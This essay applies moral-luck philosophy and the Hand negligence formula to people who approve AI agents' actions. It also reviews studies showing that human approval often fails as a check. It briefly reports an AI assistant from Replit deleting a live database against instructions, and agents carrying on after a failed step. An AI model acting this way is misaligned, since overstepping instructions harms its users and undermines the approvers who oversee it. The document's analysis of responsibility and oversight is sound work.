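# Blame and credit when a person approves an AI action and chance decides the result

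## The same approval with two different results

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Many agents ask a person for permission before a risky action, and the person who grants it is the approver. The result of the action depends partly on chance, yet people tend to judge the approver by it. Whether they are right to do so is a version of the old philosophical problem of moral luck, in which something outside a person's control affects how much blame or credit that person deserves.

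Suppose four engineers at four similar companies receive the same proposal from the same AI agent to change how a customer database stores its records. The change is worth $3,000 to the company. If it goes wrong and the backup is unusable, the company permanently loses data worth $500,000. Before approving, an engineer can spend $200 in staff time restoring the latest backup on a spare machine to see whether it works. This check reduces the chance of permanent loss from 2% to 0.2%. Some risk remains because a backup can pass the test and still fail later. All four engineers approve the change.

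| Engineer | Backup check | Chance of permanent loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | skipped | 2% | data lost |
| Omar | skipped | 2% | change works |
| Ines | made | 0.2% | data lost |
| Paul | made | 0.2% | change works |

On these figures the check is worth doing, so Ruth and Omar were careless and Ines and Paul were careful. Ruth's manager will want to talk to her about it, while Omar's manager will probably never learn that he skipped the check. The example is invented but realistic. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent failure in which an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database against instructions.

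### The control principle and four kinds of luck

Anyone who feels that Ruth and Omar deserve the same is relying on the control principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines this as the principle that people can be morally assessed only to the extent that what they are assessed for depends on factors under their control. Its corollary is that two people should not be assessed differently if the only other differences between them come from factors beyond their control. Ruth and Omar read the same proposal, skipped the same check and ran the same risk, so by the corollary they should be assessed the same. Ines and Paul should likewise be assessed the same as each other.

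Ordinary reactions support the principle in some cases. If a woman steps on your toes because someone pushed her, the urge to blame her disappears. Other reactions conflict with it. Most people blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose victim happened to trip just as the bullet arrived, although neither gunman controlled whether his victim tripped.

Thomas Nagel, in *Moral Luck* (1979), used the term "moral luck" for cases where a significant part of what someone does depends on factors beyond their control, yet we still judge them for it. Hill (2022), in *Pandemic Rule-Breakers, Moral Luck, and Blaming the Blameworthy*, thinks this definition is slightly off, because people often blame others wrongly, and what matters is whether the person deserves it. So the fact that managers blame Ruth more than Omar doesn't settle whether she deserves more blame.

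Nagel sorted luck into four kinds. Resultant luck is luck in how one's action turns out, and it is all that separates Ruth from Omar. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations one faces. Nagel imagines a man living quietly in Argentina who might have become a concentration camp officer had he not left Germany on business in 1930. On a much smaller scale, a colleague as hasty as Ruth who was on holiday that week had no proposal to approve without checking. Constitutive luck is luck in one's inclinations, capacities and temperament. Some people, for example, are anxious by nature and check everything. Causal luck is luck in how earlier circumstances determine what one does, which is more or less the classic problem of free will. Some philosophers consider causal luck redundant because they think circumstantial and constitutive luck already cover it.

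If we exclude everything that depends on any of the four kinds of luck, Nagel says, the area left for moral judgment shrinks to "an extensionless point". No company could review an incident on that basis. Arguments about approvers are mostly about resultant luck, though circumstantial luck matters more often than people notice.

### Why the careless pair and the careful pair raise different questions

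Nagel's example of a truck driver shows why comparing Ruth with Omar is different from comparing Ines with Paul. A driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel terrible, but he has nothing to reproach himself for. Nagel calls this feeling agent-regret, a term from the philosopher Bernard Williams, and says the case is not yet one of moral bad luck. If the driver was slightly at fault, for example because he hadn't had his brakes checked, and this contributed to the death, he will blame himself for the death. He would have blamed himself only slightly, for the brakes, if no child had run out.

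Hill uses the same contrast against the philosopher Roger Crisp. Crisp had compared two visitors who break a pandemic lockdown, one of whom infects a care home, with a driver who kills a toddler while reversing slowly and carefully. The visitors were at fault and the driver was not, and Hill thinks this difference drives our reactions. He also compares two surgeons who operate with unwashed hands. The one working in the 1700s, before anyone understood infection, has a complete excuse, but the one working in 2021 does not.

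Ruth and Omar are both already at fault, and the dispute is over whether the lost data adds to the blame. For Ines and Paul, the question is whether there is any fault at all. Nagel remarks that in cases of negligence, blame seems to follow the product of the person's fault and the seriousness of the outcome. This is only a rough rule, because taken literally it would clear Omar of all blame. But it explains why even people who believe in moral luck can treat Ines and Paul alike, since a larger loss adds no blame if there is no fault.

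One complication is that Ines knew a small risk remained and accepted it. Nagel holds that in some decisions under uncertainty, every choice could leave a person open to blame, depending on the result. His examples are Chamberlain signing the Munich agreement and the Decembrists leading troops into revolt against the tsar. A routine database change seems much closer to driving than to launching a revolt, since the risk is small and ordinary. Still, someone who saw every approval as a gamble would not consider Ines entirely blameless.

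### Blameworthiness, answerability, liability and credit

People who disagree about Ruth may be disagreeing about different things. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the legal philosopher Antony Duff separates two of them, answerability and blame. Being answerable means owing others an explanation or justification, whether or not one is at fault. Blame comes afterwards, if the explanation is missing or inadequate. In Duff's example, someone comes home to find their parked car badly damaged, and a driver admits having hit it. The owner shouldn't blame the driver straight away, since the driver may have swerved to avoid a small boy, or the steering of a well-kept car may have failed. But the owner can expect an explanation, and can fairly criticise a driver who shrugs and walks off.

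Duff adds that moral answerability is typically strict, meaning that people must answer even for harm they caused by blameless accident. Ines therefore has to explain the lost data just as Ruth does, but Ines has a good answer.

Whether Ines owes an explanation also depends on who is asking. Duff (2009), in *Strict Responsibility, Moral and Criminal*, argues that a person is always answerable to someone and in some role. A doctor answers to patients and colleagues for a treatment, but need not explain it to a curious acquaintance. As the engineer who approved the change, Ines owes an explanation to her employer and perhaps to the customers whose records are gone, but not to strangers on the internet.

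Philosophers disagree about how many kinds of responsibility there are. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, distinguishes the three kinds named in his title. Smith (2012), in a reply with the same main title, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and defines it as being open in principle to demands for justification. This disagreement matters little for approvers, because a sign-off expresses a judgment that the action should go ahead, and both philosophers accept that people answer for their judgments. Smith's definition fits the approval better than the loss, because a faultless loss reflects nobody's judgment. On either view, a person may have to answer for an approval without having done wrong.

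Blameworthiness is deserving blame for what one did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, many philosophers follow P. F. Strawson in explaining it through resentment, so that a person is blameworthy when it would be fitting to resent her. Customers could fittingly resent Ruth for not spending $200 to protect their records. It is harder to see what they could resent in Ines. A person can also be to blame for more things without deserving more blame. Some philosophers say that Ruth is responsible for a loss and Omar for none, but that they are equally blameworthy.

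Liability here means a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo a penalty. Duff uses the word more widely, to include liability to moral blame. A person can be legally liable without being at all to blame. Duff mentions a British water pollution offence that a person can commit without knowing it or having any reasonable way to know. The law allows convictions in such cases, though Duff thinks they are unjust.

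Good results raise the same questions about credit. Nagel finds it as irrational to give people credit for what they couldn't control as it is to blame them for it. The philosopher Telech has recently described praise as an invitation to accept moral credit, in which the person giving it and the person receiving it jointly value what was good in the action. Omar's manager may be pleased about the $3,000 and about the $200 saved, but there is little in how Omar got them that the two could value together. Ines deserves credit for checking, even though the data is gone.

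So two managers might agree that Ines owes an explanation and deserves no blame, but disagree about whether the company should compensate its customers. They might also agree that Ruth and Omar are equally to blame, but that only Ruth's company owes anyone money.

### Three forms of approval

Each of the four engineers approved a single action, but people can also give broader approval. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes both kinds as of November 2026. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run system commands or reach the network. In auto mode, it skips the routine questions, and a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Choosing auto mode in effect gives standing permission for many later actions, few of which the person can foresee in detail.

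Accepting advice differs from approving an action because the AI only recommends and the person acts, as when an engineer reads a suggested command and types it in herself. She took the last step, so she cannot say that the agent did it. Claude Code's plan mode falls between the two. The agent explores the files and writes a plan, which is advice until the user approves it. In most sessions, the agent can't edit anything before then. After approval, the agent carries out the plan, and the user either reviews each edit or lets the agent make them without review.

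A user can easily slip from approving single commands to giving standing permission. When Manual mode prompts for approval of a command, it can include an option that approves the command and switches the whole session to auto mode. In recent versions, auto mode is also the default for interactive terminal sessions, so a user who changes no settings has more or less given standing permission, after a notice the first time. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

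An approver who gave standing permission may never have reviewed and approved the specific command that caused the harm. In that case, we should judge their earlier decision to hand over this kind of work on these terms.

### Where chance enters

An agent may act differently when given the same instruction again. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agents on the same 50 professional tasks, five times each under identical settings. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of the tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail across runs. They also examined public leaderboard runs on 66 terminal tasks, with models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, where 27% to 42% of tasks switched between pass and fail.

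These percentages are uncertain. For the least steady agent, a separate round of repeats on 87 tasks gave 25% instead of 46%. Failing a test task is also very different from destroying a database. But an approver who has seen an agent succeed once has learned less than she may think. Of the 24 tasks that this agent passed at least once in the larger round, it passed only 12 every time.

Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of its runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because its results are predictable. The score drops to 0.36 at *p* = 0.8 and to zero at *p* = 0.5. They tested 15 models and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

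The approver can control some of this variation. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) traces unreliable performance to randomness during execution, ambiguous instructions and changes in how the agent goes about the task. An approver who wrote a vague instruction can't attribute the outcome entirely to luck.

The kind of luck also depends on when the engineer gives her approval. If she approves one exact command, she sees it after the agent has chosen it, so her luck in which command she was shown is circumstantial. If she approves a plan or gives standing permission, the agent keeps choosing after she approves, and the same variation in its choices becomes resultant luck.

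A different kind of chance comes from facts the approver does not know. Duff's example is a guest who knocks over a Ming vase that someone has just put behind a door. If Ruth's backup was already corrupt when she approved, nothing random had to happen afterward, and the outcome was a matter of chance only relative to what she knew. Unlike the guest, she could have found out. The $200 check reduces the risk from 2% to 0.2%, so nine tenths of the risk came from problems it would have revealed.

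Finally, an event after the decision can change the result, like Nagel's bird that flies into the path of a bullet. A disk may fail, or a connection may drop halfway through the change. Rabanser and colleagues simulate such faults by feeding agents timeouts and error messages, then compare their success rate with the normal one. They also reorder data fields and rename parameters, since an agent may fail merely because a database returns its columns differently. If Ines tested a good backup and the storage holding it failed an hour later, her loss is of this kind, and about as close to pure bad luck as the example gets.

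### The order of the steps

A fair judgement starts with a request for an explanation, as Duff does. Money and punishment come later because they depend on the answers to the earlier questions.

1. Ask the approver to explain the decision, without treating the request as an accusation.
2. Work out what the approver knew at the moment of sign-off and what a reasonable person in that position would have checked. Ruth and Ines part company here.
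3. Test whether the sign-off gave real control. Someone with ten seconds to decide and no practical way to refuse may have approved in name only.
4. Decide whether the result can change what the approver deserves, which is the dispute over resultant moral luck.
5. Correct for the effect of knowing the result. The correction reaches back to the second step, since a loss that has happened tends to look as if anyone should have seen it coming.
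6. Divide responsibility among the approver, the employer and the developer of the AI.
7. Settle who pays, and whether anyone should face a penalty.
8. Review the incident for what to change, and look at approvals like Omar's too, where the only thing that prevented a loss was luck.

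## Working out what the approver knew and should have checked

Once Ruth and Ines have explained themselves, a reviewer has to reconstruct each decision as it stood at the moment of approval. Krueger (2020), in *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World*, limits the assessment to the information a decision maker had or failed to obtain, and how the person used it. Without the words "failed to obtain", Ruth would have a perfect defence, because she didn't know the backup was bad. Krueger compares two people who buy lottery tickets. The result is no reason to praise the winner for foresight or to blame the loser. If anything, both deserve blame for playing, since a ticket costs far more than it is worth on average. Of the four engineers, Omar is the one in the winner's position.

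### What the request showed

A log entry showing that an engineer approved a command is poor evidence that she knew what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. In another group of 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, so an investigator needs to reconstruct that earlier decision.

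Even a clear request may go partly unread, since *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle approval requests from AI agents, found that they don't always read the requests they review in full. The practitioners also judged the same permission differently depending on its scope, the task and the environment. Anyone judging Ruth's approval therefore needs to know whether her screen showed that the agent was about to change the live database or only a test copy. The agent's finished code doesn't settle this, because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out, the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces.

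The reviewer should also ask what the approver knew about the agent's error rate, and how they knew it. A record of fifty changes without a problem hardly distinguishes a risk worth checking from a negligible one. If each change had a 2% chance of causing permanent loss, there would still be a 36% chance of seeing no such loss in fifty changes.

### The Hand formula

Whether Ruth should have tested the backup depends on how burdensome the test was and what it could prevent. The best-known formula for this comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court. In January 1944, six barges broke loose in New York harbour after two men readjusted the lines holding them. One, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the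 leak. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had left 21 hours earlier.

Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was at fault for his absence. Hand reviewed the earlier cases and found no general rule. He concluded that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the seriousness of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who leaves out a precaution is at fault if

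*B* < *P* × *L*

These quantities vary with place and time. A storm or a crowded harbour raises the danger. But the bargee must be able to go ashore sometimes because, as Hand wrote, "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Hand thought it fair to require someone aboard during working hours in a harbour as busy as wartime New York's.

Hand did not blame the bargee's absence for the barges breaking loose, because the men handling the lines would have ignored his protests. The absence counted against the owner only for the sinking, which a person on board could have prevented.

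For Ruth, *B* is $200. Without the check, the expected loss is 2% of $500,000, or $10,000. With the check, the risk falls to 0.2% and the expected loss to $1,000. The check therefore reduces the expected loss by $9,000, which is the figure to compare with the $200 because a precaution's benefit is only the risk it removes.

Adding the $3,000 the change is worth gives each option's expected value, which is the average result if the company faced the same decision many times.

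| Decision | Value of the change | Cost of check | Expected loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Approve without checking | $3,000 | $0 | $10,000 | −$7,000 |
| Approve after checking | $3,000 | $200 | $1,000 | +$1,800 |

Approving the change without the check is worse than refusing it. Ruth and Omar both made decisions with an expected value of minus $7,000, though Omar's happened to turn out well. Ines and Paul both made decisions with an expected value of $1,800, so Ines's approval was reasonable even though her company lost the data.

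Different facts can change the answer. Suppose the engineers could rebuild any lost data for $5,000. The $200 check would then prevent only $90 of expected loss, so skipping it would be sensible. Or suppose the database is already failing, each hour of delay costs $20,000 and the check takes an hour. Checking would then cost $20,200 to prevent $9,000 of expected loss. A reviewer therefore needs to find out the price of the check, what the company could have reversed and how much time the approver had.

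Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, reaches a similar rule without the arithmetic. He argues that people have a moral duty to find things out before acting, and to find out more when the stakes are higher. They should stop when further questions would do less good than acting now or turning to something else. Too much questioning can itself be a fault, as it might be for an engineer who spent three weeks testing a $3,000 change.

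### What a loss reveals about the approver

Often nobody recorded who made the check, and then the loss itself is evidence of what the approver knew. Baron and Hershey (1988) argue in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that a result has no direct bearing on how good a decision was, but can have an indirect bearing when the decision maker knew things that the judge doesn't. In that case, a bad result makes it more likely that the decision maker had reason to expect one.

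A loss makes it more likely that the engineer skipped the check, and Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much more likely. Suppose one engineer in five skips the check. Of 10,000 approvals, 2,000 are unchecked and lead to 40 losses, while the 8,000 checked ones lead to 16. So 40 of the 56 losses follow an unchecked approval, and a loss raises the probability that the engineer skipped the check from 20% to about 71%.

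A good outcome is almost no evidence that the engineer checked. Of the 9,944 approvals that end well, 1,960 were unchecked, so the chance that the engineer skipped the check falls only from 20% to 19.7%. To find people like Omar, a company also has to look at a sample of its successful approvals.

The 71% also depends heavily on how common carelessness is. If only one engineer in fifty skips the check, a loss raises the probability that this engineer skipped it from 2% to about 17%, so the engineer was probably careful. Someone who concludes that a loss probably means carelessness, because careless approvals often end in losses, is ignoring this starting rate. Krueger describes this mistake, known as the base-rate fallacy.

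Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, similarly objects that Hershey and Baron's later defence of judging by results relies on a probabilistic version of a familiar fallacy, "if A then B; B; therefore A". He is right that a loss doesn't prove fault. But his objection doesn't defeat the calculation above, which accounts for the starting rate and the losses that careful engineers suffer, and gives only a probability of fault. At 71%, there is still a 29% chance that the person blamed did everything right.

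With a complete record, a judge doesn't have to guess what the approver knew and checked. If the log shows that Ines restored the backup on a spare machine before approving, we know she made that check, however much data her company lost. Baron and Hershey hold that a judge who has all the relevant information the decision maker had should ignore the result when evaluating the decision. For an approval, the record should therefore include the request as it appeared on screen, the checks the approver made and any risk estimate she relied on.

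### Risks that nobody has measured

Few engineers know that a risk is 2%. They may not need to. Call the unknown chance of permanent loss *p*, and assume that the check still removes nine tenths of it. The expected values in dollars are then:

- without the check: 3,000 − 500,000*p*
- with the check: 2,800 − 50,000*p*

The check is worth making as long as *p* is above about 0.044%, or one in 2,250. Approving after the check is better than refusing as long as *p* is below 5.6%. An engineer who can only say that the risk is between one in a thousand and one in twenty should therefore make the check and then approve.

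An engineer who thinks the risk could be one in ten is in a harder position, because even a checked approval would then lose money on average. Rosebury says that when people can't get relevant knowledge, they should carefully weigh what its absence means for their plan. Here that probably means trying the change on a copy of the database first, or refusing it. If the engineer instead goes ahead as though the risk were small, saying that nobody could have known the risk is a weak excuse.

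### Culpable ignorance

In another version of Ruth's story, she skipped the check because she believed the company tested every backup overnight. The company had stopped in March and had told the engineers by email, but Ruth never opened the message. Approving would have been reasonable if her belief had been true. The question is whether her ignorance excuses her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains that people are usually judged to blame for their ignorance because of an earlier "benighting act", an action or omission that left them unaware that what they did later was wrong. Ruth's leaving the email unopened could be one. But if she didn't realise that she ought to read it, we have to ask whether she is to blame for that ignorance too, and so on back. Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and others conclude that the chain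 can end only in something the person did while believing it to be wrong. People rarely do what they believe is wrong, so the argument would excuse most ignorant wrongdoers.

Most philosophers think the argument goes wrong, but they disagree about where. Alexander Guerrero replies that a person who only suspects her action may be wrong can still be blameworthy for going ahead. That covers an engineer who approves a script knowing that she has no idea what it does, but not Ruth, who felt no doubt. William FitzPatrick thinks ignorance can be culpable when it comes from a vice such as laziness or overconfidence and the person could reasonably have been expected to do better. Others, including George Sher, think it can be enough that the person should and could have known. In Sher's example, a mother leaves the family dog in a hot car, gets caught up in a long dispute at her children's school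 and forgets about the dog. She seems to be to blame even though she has no ill will towards it.

The "should and could have known" standard is probably the most useful one for approvers. A company can state what it expects its engineers to know, then ask whether the engineer who approved the action had a fair chance to learn it. An engineer who was told only in one email among four hundred did not have much of a chance. One objection to the standard is that people don't directly control what they notice or remember.

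Suppose Ruth's ignorance was her own fault. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) distinguishes three views of whether it excuses her approval: not at all, partly or completely. Smith concluded that the first two can be defended only by accepting moral luck. She has since come to think that neither moral luck nor any other argument fully supports them. On the third view, Ruth is to blame for ignoring the email but not for the approval. A colleague who ignored the same email but had no proposal to approve that month is then equally to blame.

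### Harms that nobody foresaw

Suppose instead that the database change works, but sets off a forgotten program that emails 40,000 customers the wrong bill. Ines had thought about data loss but never about email. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that a person is to blame for a consequence only if she believed that exactly that kind of event could follow. Others require only a more general belief, such as that someone might be harmed. The first view lets people escape blame too easily by thinking of very little. The second would blame nearly everyone, since any engineer knows that a database change might harm someone. It seems better to ask whether a check worth the effort would have revealed the forgotten program.

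Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, discusses a care-home robot that helps residents to stand. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot wrench his shoulders. Porter argues that the harm is attributable to the people who decided to delegate the task, even though none of them foresaw it. In her view, they are also to blame if they were negligent in making that decision, or if the purpose of using the robot did not morally justify the risk.

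Her account suits standing permission well, because someone who lets an agent run unsupervised has usually accepted a range of possible harms without listing them. It is also stricter than the Hand formula. A gamble can have a positive expected value for the company and still be unjustified if customers bear the risk and get nothing in return.

### The chance of the harm or the chance of causing it

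Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, compares two tests of what a person must have believed to be responsible for a harm. Both use the person's own estimates before acting. The test drawn from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner is whether, by those estimates, she could have made the harm less likely. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees's test is whether she could have made it less likely that her action would cause the harm.

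Judging people by the chance of the harm usually gives the same result as judging them by their chance of causing it. Beckers imagines a case where the results differ. Two assassins each have a switch wired to the same bomb, and the second thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn his switch on. If the second turns on his own switch, the bomb is certain to explode. But because of the way the bomb is wired, he then has only a 40% chance of being a cause of the explosion, compared with 60% if he leaves his switch off. Judged by his chance of causing the harm, he would do better to make the explosion certain. This is absurd, so Beckers concludes that the chance of the harm comes first.

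The chance of causing it still matters in a firing squad. Each of ten trained shooters knows that the prisoner will die whatever he does. None of them makes the death more likely, so the first test would clear them all. Beckers therefore combines the tests. A person who did *a* meets his condition for responsibility for an outcome *O* if there was an alternative *a′* such that either

1. Pr(*O* given *a*) > Pr(*O* given *a′*), or
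2. these two are equal, and Pr(*a* causes *O*) > Pr(*a′* causes *O*).

The second clause covers the common excuse that someone else would have approved the request anyway. Suppose Ruth knows that any request she refuses goes to a colleague who approves everything unchecked. Refusing wouldn't lower the 2% risk, but Beckers would still hold her responsible if she approved without checking and the data disappeared. Under the first clause, she has a better option than refusing, because making the check and approving the change herself lowers the risk to 0.2%.

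Beckers also defines degrees of responsibility, based mainly on how far the person's action raised the chance of the harm above the lowest chance available to her. If refusing the change carries no risk, this difference is 0.02 for Ruth and 0.002 for Ines. Omar's degree of responsibility is zero because there was no loss. Ines's responsibility doesn't imply that she is to blame, because Beckers treats responsibility as something weaker than blame and leaves the costs and benefits of the alternatives to a separate theory. The Hand formula fills part of that gap by explaining why a responsible person may have done nothing wrong.

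A bigger problem with relying on the person's own estimates is that an engineer who carelessly believes a change is perfectly safe meets neither clause, and so escapes responsibility. A reviewer should instead use the estimate that the engineer's evidence supported, including evidence she could easily have obtained.

### Late records and revised risks

This step often goes wrong because it relies on a record written after the loss. The bargee in *Carroll Towing* made up a story about his absence, and the Second Circuit treated that as evidence that he had no excuse. Most late records aren't deliberately false, but an engineer who remembers "looking at the backup" may sincerely believe that she tested it. Rosebury advises people to be especially suspicious of excuses for their own conduct, because they have an interest in believing them. A reviewer should give much more weight to a log entry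 made before the result than to an account written afterward.

The other common error is to revise the risk estimate once the result is known, which experiments on hindsight bias suggest people do without noticing. Suppose that after Ines's loss, a manager decides the original risk must have been 20% rather than 2%, despite learning nothing new about what Ines knew. If the check still removes nine tenths of the risk, 2% remains, and her reasonable approval now seems reckless, with an expected value of minus $7,200.

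The loss may still be a good reason to raise the risk estimate for next time. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck of unknown composition, where each card drawn gives some evidence about the rest. So the review should keep two estimates of the risk. Ines should be judged by the one based on the evidence available when she approved the change, and the next engineer should use the current one.

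## Testing whether the sign-off gave real control

A good record can show that Ruth clicked "approve" and what she knew at the time, but it may not show whether she had real control. If the agent would have made the change anyway, or her employer would have fired her for refusing, it seems unfair to blame her much for approving.

She would have lacked what is usually called meaningful human control, which is enough control for an AI system to respond to human reasons and for a person to be properly responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people must keep such control over lethal force, but they had no detailed account of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two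 conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

### Tracking and tracing

Putting a person "in the loop" is not enough to give her control, because her whole job might be "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". Even someone who affects the result may lack control if she misjudges what the system can do.

Tracking means that the system's behaviour changes with the relevant human reasons. We test for it by asking what would have happened if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies without error. It was detecting snow, which happened to be in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An approver can have the same flaw, since an engineer who approves everything has a perfect record as long as every request is safe.

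Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept this, but poor training leads them to overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets both requirements, so the tracing condition fails and there is a responsibility gap.

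Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, an engineer who is too tired to read her sixtieth request may have chosen to keep going after her twentieth.

An action can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control, which is part of why we can blame him. Likewise, if Ruth had real control, that counts against her.

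### One click on a plan

Suppose the agent shows Ruth a plan with four steps: copy the customer records, convert the copies, switch the website to the new database and delete the originals. The plan has an "Approve" button below it.

Ruth's approval lets the reasons against the change affect what happens only if she learns of them, she responds to them, and the agent obeys her. If the plan says "clean up" instead of "delete the originals", she may never learn of the most important reason. The agent may also disobey, as Replit's assistant did when it deleted a live database against instructions. A reviewer could ask what would have happened if a colleague had told Ruth, a minute before she approved, that the backup was corrupt. If the change would have gone ahead anyway, her approval didn't give her real control over it.

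Tracing can fail here much as it did with the weapon. Ruth knows her manager will hold her responsible, but she believes the agent stops whenever a step fails. Its developer knows the agent sometimes carries on, but thinks the user is responsible.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that the relevant reasons and understanding may be those of designers or policy-makers instead of the operator. Suppose Ruth's company blocks every deletion until a database administrator has tested the backup. Deletions are then under meaningful human control even if Ruth never reads a plan, but the control isn't hers. To decide how much blame or credit Ruth deserves, we need to ask how much of the control was hers.

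### Five questions about the approver

Devitt (2022), writing about military teams of people and AI systems, holds that we can blame a person only if she knew the situation, could intervene and had autonomy over the decision. Applied to an approval, these conditions give five practical questions. The table lists the answers for Ruth and for Tariq, a fictional night worker at a payments company who approves an agent's proposals to freeze customers' accounts.

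| Question | Ruth | Tariq |
|---|---|---|
| Could the approver understand the request? | The plan named the live database and the deletion | The screen showed an account number and a risk score |
| Could they refuse it? | Yes, and the old database would have kept working | Yes, but the agent would have sent it to the next worker |
| Could they stop it afterwards? | Yes, until the last step | No, the freeze took effect at once |
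| Did they have enough time? | There was no deadline | Ten seconds |
| Could they refuse without penalty? | Yes | Each refusal reduced his bonus |

Ruth had real control and Tariq had very little. Most approvers probably have an amount somewhere in between. Control also depends on the request. Ten seconds is plenty of time to refuse "delete all customer accounts" but too little to judge a 300-line script.

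The theory of responsibility that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on treats coercive threats as an excuse. The threat of a smaller bonus is hardly coercive, so it reduces Tariq's blame a little at most. A credible threat of dismissal would reduce it much more.

A person who had no control at the moment of approval may still have had some earlier. Van den Hoven argues that operators should find out in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot could have checked this but didn't, and the aircraft's systems then prevent him from avoiding a collision, he may be responsible for the collision. By the same reasoning, Tariq might be at fault for accepting ten-second approvals without complaint, if he had a real chance to object. But pilots have to trust engineers and inspectors about much that they can't check themselves, just as Tariq has to trust whoever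 built his screen.

### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because if one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%.

A better test is to show people a command they clearly should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The AI model that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

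The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands over time, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue."

Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so engineers working on a real database may well be more careful. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. And even engineers who refused three times as often as the testers would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

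If Ruth approved a bad command after fifty harmless ones, most people in her position would probably have done the same. This suggests that the last prompt gave her much less control than the first, though it doesn't mean her approval was careful.

Users seem to treat plans differently from permission prompts, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of the prompts. Many plan rejections may have nothing to do with danger, since a user can dislike a design, but people who reject a plan have usually read some of it. Approving one plan may therefore give an engineer more control than approving fifty commands, as long as the agent keeps to the plan. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, so many sessions have no approvals of individual commands to examine.

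Approvers may also trust an AI too much even when they are fresh, a tendency called automation bias. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to revise deliberately wrong scores on student work. Each score was either too harsh or too lenient, and was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the label said AI than if it said a person. For example, an error of 5 points under the human label would be about 6 under the AI label. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

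More than half of the effect came from the experts crediting the algorithm with more ability and responsibility when it was harsh. If the same is true outside grading, this is a problem for Tariq, because every proposal to freeze an account is harsh.

### Choosing from six options or one

An approver who can only accept or decline has fewer options than one who can choose a different action. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how such limits affect people's sense of responsibility. Each of the 274 people in the final sample supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, it left six, four, two or one to choose from.

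In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale. Those who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who could select two, four or six. They also saw themselves as less of a cause of the crash and felt they had understood it less. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly.

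The findings about the AI are less clear. According to the abstract, judgments of the AI's responsibility did not change between groups, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six. Judgments of the developer's responsibility didn't differ significantly.

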